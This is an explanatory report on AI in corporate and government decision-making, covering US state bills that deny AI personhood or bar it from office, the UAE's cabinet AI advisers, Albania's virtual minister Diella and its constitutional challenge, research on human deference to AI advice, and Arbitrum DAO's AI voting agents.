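The House Technology and Innovation Committee heard the bill three times in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed it. In late November 2026 the bill was still in that committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The two-year session runs through the end of 2026, so a legislator will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it by then.

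### Missouri's version

Missouri's *HB 1769*, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has nearly the same clauses. It bars AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, and voids any such appointment. It holds owners and users responsible for harm and limits developers' liability to defects. A similar bill, HB 1462, came before the Missouri House in 2025.

The Missouri and Ohio bills differ more on responsibility than on who may hold office. Missouri's would void any attempt to put the blame "solely" on an AI system and leave liability with the people or organisations that control it. Ohio's would protect parent companies from liability, with listed exceptions. Missouri's would let courts hold parent companies and major stakeholders directly accountable in much the same circumstances, if the AI has caused significant harm. A victim might find Missouri's wording easier to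 use, although they would have to prove similar facts under either bill.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Other states deny AI personhood without mentioning boards or company office. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review. Utah's law denies personhood to eleven categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy this list. The Utah law is part of a wider campaign against giving nature legal rights, as some American towns have tried to do for rivers.

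Denying AI legal personhood does not always keep it from office. If company law already requires directors to be natural persons, a separate personhood law does not change who can be a director. Where the law allows any "person" to manage a business, defining "person" to exclude AI does bar it from that role. A club or DAO with no legal form can write its own voting rules, so it could count an AI agent's vote without calling the agent a person, though a court might refuse to enforce the result.

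The sponsors of Tennessee's law, House Bill 849 and its twin, Senate Bill 837, were worried about AI holding office. Their announcement, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office in Wyoming and abroad. The original bill included definitions of "life" and "natural person", but the Senate replaced the whole text on 6 April 2026, according to Legilist's *sb 837*. The new version only excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in Tennessee's code.

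Tennessee's SB 837 became law, although PRIA's *Tennessee SB 0837* marks it as failed. The PRIA page records votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, but its list of events stops on 15 April, when the legislature sent the bill to the governor. The legislature's later action record, which FastDemocracy reproduces on its page for the House bill, shows that the Senate bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. Tennessee gives these chapter numbers only to enacted laws. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* dates the bill's passage to 23 April, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. The law firm Orrick also lists it as in force from 23 April, but describes the broader definitions that the Senate had removed.

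Tennessee law excludes AI systems only from positions that the code reserves for a "person". It does not expressly ban them from serving as directors or chief executives.

Oklahoma came close to passing a similar law. House Bill 3546 would have denied personhood to AI systems and other inanimate objects, partly to stop anyone from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The House approved it 94 to 2 on 23 March 2026. PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* shows that a Senate committee also approved it and that it reached the list of bills awaiting debate on 21 April, but it went no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of his ideas.

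In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law under which AI could not count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The proposal is aimed at people who use AI to carry out crimes, according to Buczek (2026) in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. As reported, it deals with who is to blame after a crime and does not address who may hold company office.

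| State | Measure | Denies personhood | Expressly bars company office | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Yes | No | In force |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Yes | No | In force |
| Utah | 2024 law | Yes | No | In force, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Yes, by defining "person" | No | In force since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Yes | No | Stalled in the Senate |
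| Kentucky | Camuel's proposal | Yes | No | Proposed |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Yes | Yes | In House committee |
| Missouri | HB 1769 | Yes | Yes | No record of enactment |

Rost objects that none of these measures expires or requires a scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally is a separate question from whether they should run companies. A legislature could bar them from boards because they cannot pay damages, and that reason would still apply if scientists concluded that some of them were conscious. The Ohio and Missouri bills address both questions together, declaring AI nonsentient in the same text that bars it from office.

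### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that software could already run a company with no human in charge, because LLCs are so flexible. Someone would set up an LLC as its only member and adopt an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company acts, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder would then transfer the program and some money to the company and resign, leaving it with no members.

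The company is a legal person, although the program still is not. The company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's choices.

American LLC laws, however, normally dissolve a company that has no members. Under the uniform act that many states have used as a model, this happens after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder could use the operating agreement to remove the 90-day rule before leaving, because it is not on the act's list of rules that such an agreement cannot change.

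Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) because he thinks it goes against the purpose of laws that treat an LLC as a vehicle for its members. The wording of the uniform act is also a problem, because it describes an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Once the last member has left, a court might doubt that any agreement remains for the program to carry out.

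A founder could try to avoid that objection by setting up two LLCs and making each the only member of the other. Each would then have a member, but no human would own either. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that software could control companies in ways like these. He considers this dangerous because criminals could use such companies and the threat of punishment would not deter a program. He also doubts that states would prevent this, since they compete for companies' registration fees.

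Even if Bayern is right, his method would not put an AI system on a Delaware corporation's board, because Delaware requires directors to be natural persons and an LLC is not one. The LLC could take a seat in a jurisdiction that accepts corporate directors, and it could hold shares or DAO tokens and vote with them. Ohio's bill might not prevent this, because it bars an AI system from serving as a manager or in a "similar role", and Bayern's company needs no manager, only an agreement to follow the program. A judge would have to decide whether the program's role under that agreement is a "similar role".

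The company would also need help from people. It would have to file reports, pay fees and keep a registered agent to receive legal papers, and a bank would want to know who controlled its account. Those people could stop cooperating, and the state could dissolve the company if it failed to file its reports.

### Wyoming's algorithmically managed DAOs

Wyoming went further than other states in writing software management into law. Its 2021 statute lets DAOs register as a kind of LLC, and originally let them choose management by their members or by an algorithm. If a DAO chose an algorithm, the statute placed management in the DAO's smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out set instructions. The contract had to be updatable so that people could correct mistakes.

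In 2022 the Wyoming legislature reworded its provision on DAO management, which now gives management to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts. This makes it harder to argue that software could run a Wyoming DAO alone, though a DAO can still leave much of its management to programs.

A smart contract is also usually much simpler than an AI system. It might release money from the treasury whenever a proposal reaches quorum and wins a majority, and anyone who can read the code can predict the result. If the contract used a language model to choose which proposals to fund, the members would be relying on judgements they could not predict from the code. Wyoming's statute was written for the first kind of program, and it makes neither kind a member.

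Under Wyoming's DAO statute, members owe the organisation and one another only good faith and fair dealing, not the wider duties of a company director, unless the DAO's own documents provide otherwise. An operator whose AI agent voted carelessly would therefore be harder to sue than a careless corporate director. But the operator, not the agent, would still own the tokens and therefore hold the membership.

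### Many companies running on one model

If lawmakers let AI systems act through companies of their own, limited liability would protect the owners, who would normally lose only what they had invested. *Personhood for AI Entities*, by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, examines who would pay for the harm. Solum (2026) highly recommends the paper in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*.

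Zucca's first concern is that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create. An owner with $1 million at risk could split the same business among 100 companies with $10,000 each. If one of them caused $1 million of harm, the victim could recover only $10,000. A minimum capital requirement for each company would not help much, because the owner could keep dividing the business. Even splitting it into a few companies would preserve most of the owner's protection from liability.

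The second concern is that many of these companies would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. Insurance works best when failures are independent. If 100 companies each have a 1-in-250 chance of causing $1 million of harm in a given year, an insurer can expect claims to average $400,000 a year. If the failures are independent, claims would exceed $3 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If all the companies share one defect, the average is the same, but the claims come as a single loss of $100 million about once in 250 years.

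Insurance regulation often makes this worse by requiring only enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but one year in 200. The insurer in the example would need about $3 million to meet that standard if failures were independent, but nothing with the shared defect, because the disaster happens in only 0.4% of years and the rule ignores the worst 0.5%. Zucca argues that such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

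The model's developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk. He calculates that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe how carefully the developer works, it should bear the full harm that its defects cause.

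He would therefore add together the liabilities of companies under common control, make developers liable for defects and require them to hold capital to pay. Ohio's bill is weaker on both points. It makes a parent company liable if it deliberately underfunded a company to avoid damages, but a victim may find that intention hard to prove. It also makes developers liable for defects but does not require them to hold capital to pay.

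The same problem would arise if one firm supplied AI directors to 100 boards through 100 small companies. Each board might consider its own AI director a modest risk, but a single flaw in the model could lead all 100 to make the same bad investment. None of the small companies could repay more than a tiny part of the loss.

### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws regulate particular decisions rather than who may hold office. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026, prevents employers from relying exclusively on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Hale's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

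Legislators have also tried to limit AI's role in other decisions. A Virginia bill that failed in 2026 would have stopped lenders from using an automated system to refuse credit unless a natural person had reviewed the application and approved the refusal, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In Oklahoma, Maynard's House Bill 3545 would have required human oversight of high-risk decisions by state agencies, but it stalled along with his personhood bill. Oklahoma did pass a law that, HPPR reports, forbids schools from using AI as the primary basis for grading pupils or deciding whether they move up a year.

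These laws protect the person a decision is about, whereas the rules on directors mainly protect the company, its shareholders and its creditors. A company with an all-human board could break California's law by letting software dismiss warehouse workers, and a company with an AI system on its board could comply by leaving dismissals to a human manager.

Both kinds of rule matter when a group of humans and AI systems makes the decision itself. For example, a disciplinary panel might consist of two managers and an AI system. If one manager and the AI voted to dismiss a worker and the other manager voted against, the employer could argue that it did not rely exclusively on AI, since two humans considered the case and one agreed with the result, even though the AI's vote was decisive. A law requiring a majority of the human members to agree would have prevented the dismissal.

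## The United Arab Emirates and Albania: AI in the cabinet room

An organisation can avoid most of the legal problems of AI directors by letting an AI system advise without voting. The quorum then depends on the human members alone, and nobody has to sign a ballot for a program. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) chose this arrangement for its cabinet and the boards of its federal bodies. Albania gave a program the title of minister, but the country's prime minister is responsible for what the program does.

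### Aiden Insight, an observer in Abu Dhabi

The Emirati government could draw on an example from business. In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI system named Aiden Insight a non-voting observer's seat on its board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Fortune (2024) valued IHC at $238 billion and described it as the country's largest listed company. IHC (2024) announced that the Emirati AI company G42 had built Aiden with Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both IHC and G42.

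Aiden attended its first board meeting on 6 May 2024, according to IHC. By November it had recommended that the company pay more attention to collecting money it was owed, strengthen its governance and introduce AI faster across its departments. The supplier of an AI system has an obvious interest in that last recommendation. IHC published the advice alongside a 49.4% rise in revenue over nine months, but Aiden's first meeting was in the fifth of those months, and there is no way to tell whether it contributed to the rise.

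Syed Basar Shueb, IHC's chief executive, said the company's executives "adopted and implemented" Aiden's recommendations. The same IHC press release attributes to Aiden a statement that it is a "C-level AI", meaning one with senior executive rank, and that it carries out strategic tasks. A board supervises the executives, so an observer that also works for them is helping to review its own work.

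Aiden has extensive access to the company's internal data. IHC told Reddy (2024), in *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*, that this makes its advice more relevant than a public chatbot's. In 2025 the company introduced a second version, which it developed with a firm called aleria. Directors can ask it questions and get instant answers, according to a press release on Zawya. IHC runs this version on its own premises, which keeps confidential papers inside the company but also means that outsiders know about Aiden's performance only from IHC's publicity.

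### One adviser for the federal government

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, extended the idea to the whole federal government on 20 June 2025. He announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, which makes recommendations to the cabinet, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system is meant to support decisions, analyse them in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

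Sheikh Mohammed announced the decision in a few lines, as part of a reshuffle that also created a ministry of foreign trade, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. He did not explain whether the system could put items on an agenda, whether minutes would record its advice, or what a board should do if it and the system disagreed.

A trade newsletter, Middle East AI News, reports that the decision followed a successful trial in cabinet meetings. The official announcement does not mention a trial, and the newsletter uses AI to help write its articles. The newsletter traces the system to the Regulatory Intelligence Office, which the cabinet set up in April 2025 to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The office's project links federal and local laws with court rulings and government procedures. The 70% figure does not measure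 the quality of the laws.

### The system during 2026

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It reviews policies and legislation before they reach the cabinet and supervises the government's growing use of AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Under the 2025 decision, the council supervising this change has an AI system as an advisory member.

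The cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September. Its 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each item, compare it with practice abroad and with the country's priorities, and then make recommendations. They also help ministers follow up on decisions at any hour. The advisors use "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Restricting the sources can protect the cabinet from false information on the web, but whoever approves them can also keep inconvenient evidence from ministers.

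At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of AI agents, "within a governed framework". The system is meant to keep work going and speed up decisions. It may affect ministers' control more than the 32 advisors do. If the agents only draft decisions and circulate them for approval, the ministers still decide, though perhaps with less discussion. If the agents can issue routine decisions themselves, the cabinet has handed over some of its power to a system that officially only advises. It is unclear from the government's account which of these the agents will do.

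Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has also brought AI into its own government. In September, its Executive Council used an agentic AI platform at a meeting for the first time, and AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes", according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). There, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince, approved a nurseries project and the expansion of a strategy to make the emirate more liveable.

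It is unclear how the Cabinet AI Advisor relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System. Middle East AI News treats the advisor as building on the earlier system, but the government's account of the September meeting does not mention that system. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, which is one sentence long, describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member on all the boards. None of these official accounts names the underlying model or the people who write its instructions. They also give no example of advice that a board rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often the human members disagree with it.

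### How advice can outweigh a vote

Advice can affect a board's decisions more than a vote can. Suppose each of a board's seven human directors is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. The proposal passes half the time.

If an AI system replaces one of the seven and always votes in favour, the proposal needs only three of the six human votes. It then passes about 66% of the time.

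Suppose instead that all seven humans keep their seats and the AI recommends the proposal but has no vote. If each director follows its advice one time in five and otherwise decides as before, each has a 60% chance of voting in favour, and the proposal passes about 71% of the time. The AI then has more influence than it had with a vote. If the directors follow its advice two times in five, the proposal passes about 87% of the time.

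The effect is larger still when one system advises many boards. Suppose 50 federal boards are each considering whether to move their records to the same cloud provider, and about 25 would agree without an adviser. If one system recommended the move to all of them and the directors followed it two times in five, about 44 boards would agree. Each board would have followed its own procedures, and its minutes would show an ordinary vote by human directors.

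Fifty advisers with different methods would probably recommend the move to some boards and not to others, and many of their mistakes would cancel out, whereas a single adviser would repeat its mistake with every board. Anyone who secretly altered the system's instructions could influence all the boards at once, a form of capture that requires no illegitimate votes.

The Emirati government may consider this uniformity an advantage. It owns the companies and can already tell its ministries to follow one national policy. But separate boards are useful partly because one may notice a problem another has missed, and a shared adviser makes that less likely.

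### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI program called Diella as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. Its job was to oversee all public procurement, meaning the government's purchases of goods and services, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Procurement in Albania is vulnerable to corruption. DW reports that Rama promised public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

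President Bajram Begaj signed the decrees for the new government within days. They covered 16 ministries as well as the virtual one, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. The decrees made Prime Minister Rama legally responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry of artificial intelligence, as the Albanian Government explains on its website. They did not appoint Diella in the way they appointed the human ministers.

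The same arrangement applied when Diella first addressed parliament. A human minister would have spoken in their own right, but Diella used part of Rama's speaking time. Rama's reason for sharing it was that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The speech included a complaint that critics had hurt Diella by calling it unconstitutional.

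### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. In their view, this also bypassed the constitutional safeguards for appointing a minister.

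The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. According to its announcement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), it considered three possible grounds for hearing the case. The court can review general rules, but it found that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. It can settle conflicts between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such conflict. It can also review the appointment of constitutional officials, but it did not regard Diella as an official.

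The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It held that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister and what other posts a minister may hold do not apply to it. The court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. It also found that there was no ministry in the legal sense, because a ministry needs its own organisation, property and legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed and would have struck down the provisions, as Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

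The opposition lost partly because the court agreed with it that Diella was not a minister. The ruling also limits what the government can do with the program. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. If Diella alone chose the winner of a tender, a losing company could cite the ruling to argue that no authorised official had made the decision.

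A drawback of the ruling is that Diella is not subject to the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts, which help to keep people with conflicts of interest out of government. The public has to rely instead on the supervision of the people who run Diella.

### The people behind the avatar

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which manages much of Albania's digital infrastructure, developed Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director general and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

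No court has yet ruled on these accusations, and they do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But they expose a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who choose a program's data or write its instructions can take bribes even though the program cannot.

There is also little sign that Diella has begun its main task. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, bne IntelliNews reported Rama's position that Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella was making decisions autonomously.

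Rama also plans to bring AI into parliament. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes 83 AI assistants, each of which would serve one member of parliament. They would record debates, brief members on missed sessions and suggest responses to opponents. The government expects the assistants to be working by the end of 2026.

Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in the 2025 election, so the assistants could advise a majority of parliament. If they all ran on the same model and suggested the same response to an amendment, their suggestions might determine whether it passed, even though elected members would cast every vote.

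### Whether withholding the vote is enough

Withholding the vote from an AI system has practical advantages. If the system fails, the board can still meet, and if its advice is poor, the board can stop using it without removing a director. If someone challenges the AI's role, a court does not have to recount the votes, whereas it might have to for SKAI, which has a seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The human members also remain legally responsible for their decisions.

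But members may be reluctant to reject the advice even if they are free to. A minister who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why, whereas one who followed it can cite the advice. In the UAE, the prime minister also publicly supports the system, so a junior board member might hesitate to criticise it.

An AI adviser can make disagreement easier if its operators design it to. Soohwan Lee and colleagues tested this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). They formed 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior, and had them make decisions with and without a language model that presented counterarguments. With the model, participants reported a more flexible atmosphere and greater satisfaction with the discussion and its result, and the improvement was especially clear for the junior members. Mental workload rose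 slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

These results concern how people experienced the discussion, and a group can be satisfied with a bad decision. They still suggest that AI could be useful in a cabinet where junior ministers rarely contradict the prime minister. A program does not risk a career by disagreeing, so it can raise an objection that everyone else is avoiding, if its operator allows it.

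An AI critic can also challenge another AI. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from an AI model and added a language model that argued against the majority's opinion in some groups and against the recommendation in others. The researchers found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately, following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

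This evidence suggests that a cabinet that receives AI advice should also receive the best case against that advice. The Emirati government's description of its 32 advisors mentions impact assessments and recommendations, but no advisor whose job is to oppose the others.

### When people stop checking

Adding people to a decision does not necessarily improve the checking of AI advice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang and colleagues asked individuals and groups to predict, with help from an AI model, whether criminal defendants would offend again. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in that decision than individuals were. A board of seven may therefore be less likely than a single director to reject bad advice, although it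 may stand by the decision more firmly if it does.

Better advice can also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Some recruiters had help from a more accurate AI system and some from a less accurate one. Those with the better system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. The recruiters worked alone, so the result may not apply to a board, but directors who have received good advice for a year have a similar reason to stop reading the full board papers.

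The number of advisers may matter too. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several. The arguments were the same, but people felt more pressure from several agents and moved further towards the agents' position. Ministers could react the same way to 32 advisers, even if a single model produced all the recommendations.

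Human judgement does not reliably correct these problems. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding the people tended to make the results worse. A cabinet would need to know on which questions the AI was better before it could use this finding to justify letting the AI decide alone.

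### From the laboratory to the cabinet

Real cabinets and boards differ from these groups in ways that could increase or reduce deference. Ministers have worked together for years and have their own staff, who can check the advice for mistakes. They also have rivals, and a minister whose budget is at stake will probably read an unfavourable recommendation closely. But ministers have far more business to get through than a volunteer with one task, and some owe their jobs to the person who introduced the AI.

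A cabinet's decision is also harder to judge than a prediction about a defendant, which researchers can check against what the defendant later did. A new housing policy may take ten years to show results, and ministers will still disagree about whether it was worth the cost. Accuracy in an experiment is therefore weak evidence about the quality of political advice, which often depends on whose interests matter most.

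None of the experiments followed a group through years of regular use, and most used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that people may check their output less and miss more of the remaining mistakes.

A government could measure how much its board members defer to an AI system. The board secretary could ask each member to record a provisional vote before the system gave its advice, then compare those votes with the final ones. If members nearly always moved towards the advice, even when it later proved wrong, the board would know that its formal control had little effect on the decision. Boards could also practise on old cases with a deliberate error in the advice, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons.

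## Arbitrum: AI agents voting with seven million delegated tokens

Arbitrum DAO, which governs the blockchains Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova, has let AI agents cast votes that count. In September 2024 it delegated 7,000,000 ARB tokens from its treasury to a voting pool set up for people with few tokens. About six months later Event Horizon, the team that ran the pool, replaced manual voting with AI agents.

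### A pool for small holders

Someone with $500 of ARB has almost no chance of changing a result, so it makes sense for them not to vote. Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) argued that the DAO was losing the ideas of thousands of such people, and proposed lending them the treasury's voting power. Anyone who passed an identity check could get a free voter pass, which they could not sell or give away. The people who voted in the pool would decide how it voted with all 7,000,000 ARB.

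Event Horizon called this "implicit delegation" because pass holders who did not vote in effect delegated their share to those who did. The fewer people voted, the more weight each voter had, and Event Horizon expected this to attract more voters. The delegation would last a year. The DAO also paid 325,000 ARB: 200,000 to the team and 125,000 to a five-member oversight committee.

The committee held the tokens in a shared wallet, so Event Horizon could vote with them but not spend them. Any three of the committee's five members, one of whom came from Event Horizon, could change the pool's vote to an abstention. The DAO could also recall the tokens through a vote on Snapshot, a website where DAOs hold votes without recording them on the blockchain. According to *Event Horizon Proposal Review*, the main remaining risk, apart from someone breaking into Event Horizon's accounts, was that the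 team would not vote as it had promised.

Few people voted when the pool considered, in November 2024, whether the DAO should compensate grant winners for late payments. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Restitution For Extensively Delayed ArbitrumDAO Minigrant Winners* (2024) records 14 votes in favour, three against and one abstention. The winners wanted 28,310 ARB in total, and the 14 voters in favour directed a block of seven million tokens, about 250 times that amount.

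Event Horizon had predicted a few thousand voters. In its mid-term report, it said an average of 10 to 15 had voted on each proposal in the first six months, and called this "not good". With ten voters, each had the weight of 700,000 ARB.

### From people to agents

After dozens of calls with users, Event Horizon concluded that extra voting power did not make up for the work of voting. A conscientious voter had to read proposals and long forum threads, attend calls, vote on two websites and explain both votes. The team therefore gave each user an AI agent. The user answered a few questions in under two minutes, and the agent voted on every proposal until the user told it otherwise. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote, read its reasons and tell it to vote differently.

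The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks, but some of them may not have been following the DAO's business. Event Horizon noted that agents would continue to vote "in perpetuity" once someone had set them up, so a user who lost interest after a day still counted as a voter. Event Horizon also planned to treat continued use of an agent as a sign of satisfaction, which would count users who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied.

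Event Horizon wanted the agents to be proxies for people rather than independent voters. Unlike ordinary AI proxies, they voted with tokens that belonged to the DAO, not to the users. Event Horizon described access to the pool as "a free privilege and not a right", and it could freeze any agent it found suspicious.

Event Horizon defended the switch by arguing that it doesn't matter who casts a vote as long as it reflects what the user wants. In its view, 1,000 agents that vote as their users would 95% of the time are clearly better than ten people voting for themselves. It did not report how accurate its own agents were.

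The argument also depends on what kind of mistakes the agents make. Suppose 48% of 10,000 users support a spending proposal and 52% oppose it. If each agent has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, about 48.4% of the agents vote in favour and the proposal fails. But suppose the agents are slightly biased towards new spending. Every supporter's agent votes correctly, but one in ten opponents' agents votes in favour. Support rises to 53.2% and the proposal passes, even though about 95% of the agents voted as their users wished.

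Event Horizon's agents were similar enough to make this a real danger. When the pool voted on a scheme to support new projects, 78 votes in favour came with essentially the same stated reason, according to Event Horizon's summary on the DAO's forum. The team later acknowledged that the similarity of its agents was one of the method's greatest limitations. Written instructions changed an agent's reasoning only slightly, and the team thought that larger differences would require further training of the models.

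Publishing reasons made the pool easier to question than many human delegates, but the reasons did not always explain the result. Before the surge in agents, for example, the pool voted against a plan to invest part of the treasury. At most two of the nine voters in Event Horizon's summary gave a reason for opposing the plan. Others may have voted against it without giving a reason, but an outsider could not tell from the summary why the pool voted as it did.

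### How the pool turned many votes into one

Event Horizon copied each of the DAO's proposals to its own platform, where every agent had one vote. It then used all its delegated tokens to vote in the DAO for whichever option had won on the platform, according to its documentation.

In its mid-term report, Event Horizon estimated that each voter in the pool represented about 43,000 ARB, which made each one roughly the 65th largest voter in the DAO. With seven million ARB in the pool, that implies slightly more than 160 voters. Event Horizon also calculated that the pool had increased the number of people voting with more than 1,000 ARB, then worth about $500, by 57%. There were about 280 such voters outside the pool, so this figure also implies about 160 voters in it.

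No agent could direct 43,000 ARB by itself, though, because the pool votes as a block. Suppose 90 agents vote for a proposal and 60 against. The pool casts all 7,000,000 ARB in favour, including the 2,800,000 that the 60 opponents nominally represent, so the opponents would have done better without the pool. If 16 of the supporters voted against the proposal instead, the pool would cast all its ARB against it.

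Real votes were sometimes this divided. In October 2025, Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation* recorded 229 votes for a pay proposal, 123 against and 32 abstentions. Because the rule was winner-take-all, just under 60% of the votes were enough to commit the entire block.

Elections with several candidates make the problem worse. In Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a poll on the 2026 elections to the same council, the leading candidate received 152 of 385 votes, or 39.5%. Giving that candidate the whole block would have ignored the first choice of most agents.

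Event Horizon wanted to fix this with software that would let it split the block in proportion to the agents' votes. In the example of 90 votes to 60, the pool would cast 4,200,000 ARB in favour and 2,800,000 against. Its net effect on the result would fall from 7,000,000 ARB to 1,400,000.

### Fake voters

Shortly before the number of agents rose sharply, someone launched a Sybil attack on the pool. About 30 voters took part that day. Event Horizon suspected a troll from the DAO's circle of delegates and blamed an identity check that was too easy to pass.

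The team then tightened its checks:

- It blocked VPNs, services that hide where a user is connecting from, and looked for many agents coming from one internet address.
- It read users' conversations with their agents to find suspiciously similar instructions.
- It could freeze a group of agents, after which it would give the DAO its reasons, and the users could appeal in public.
- It extended the time for the DAO's custodians to veto a pool vote to 22 hours after the pool's vote closed. It also promised to warn them about narrow results and late rushes of votes.

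These checks made cheating harder, but they also gave Event Horizon some control over who could vote. A dishonest operator could have frozen agents whose votes it disliked and called them suspicious. Event Horizon acknowledged the "greater centralization" but considered it justified because the pool was free.

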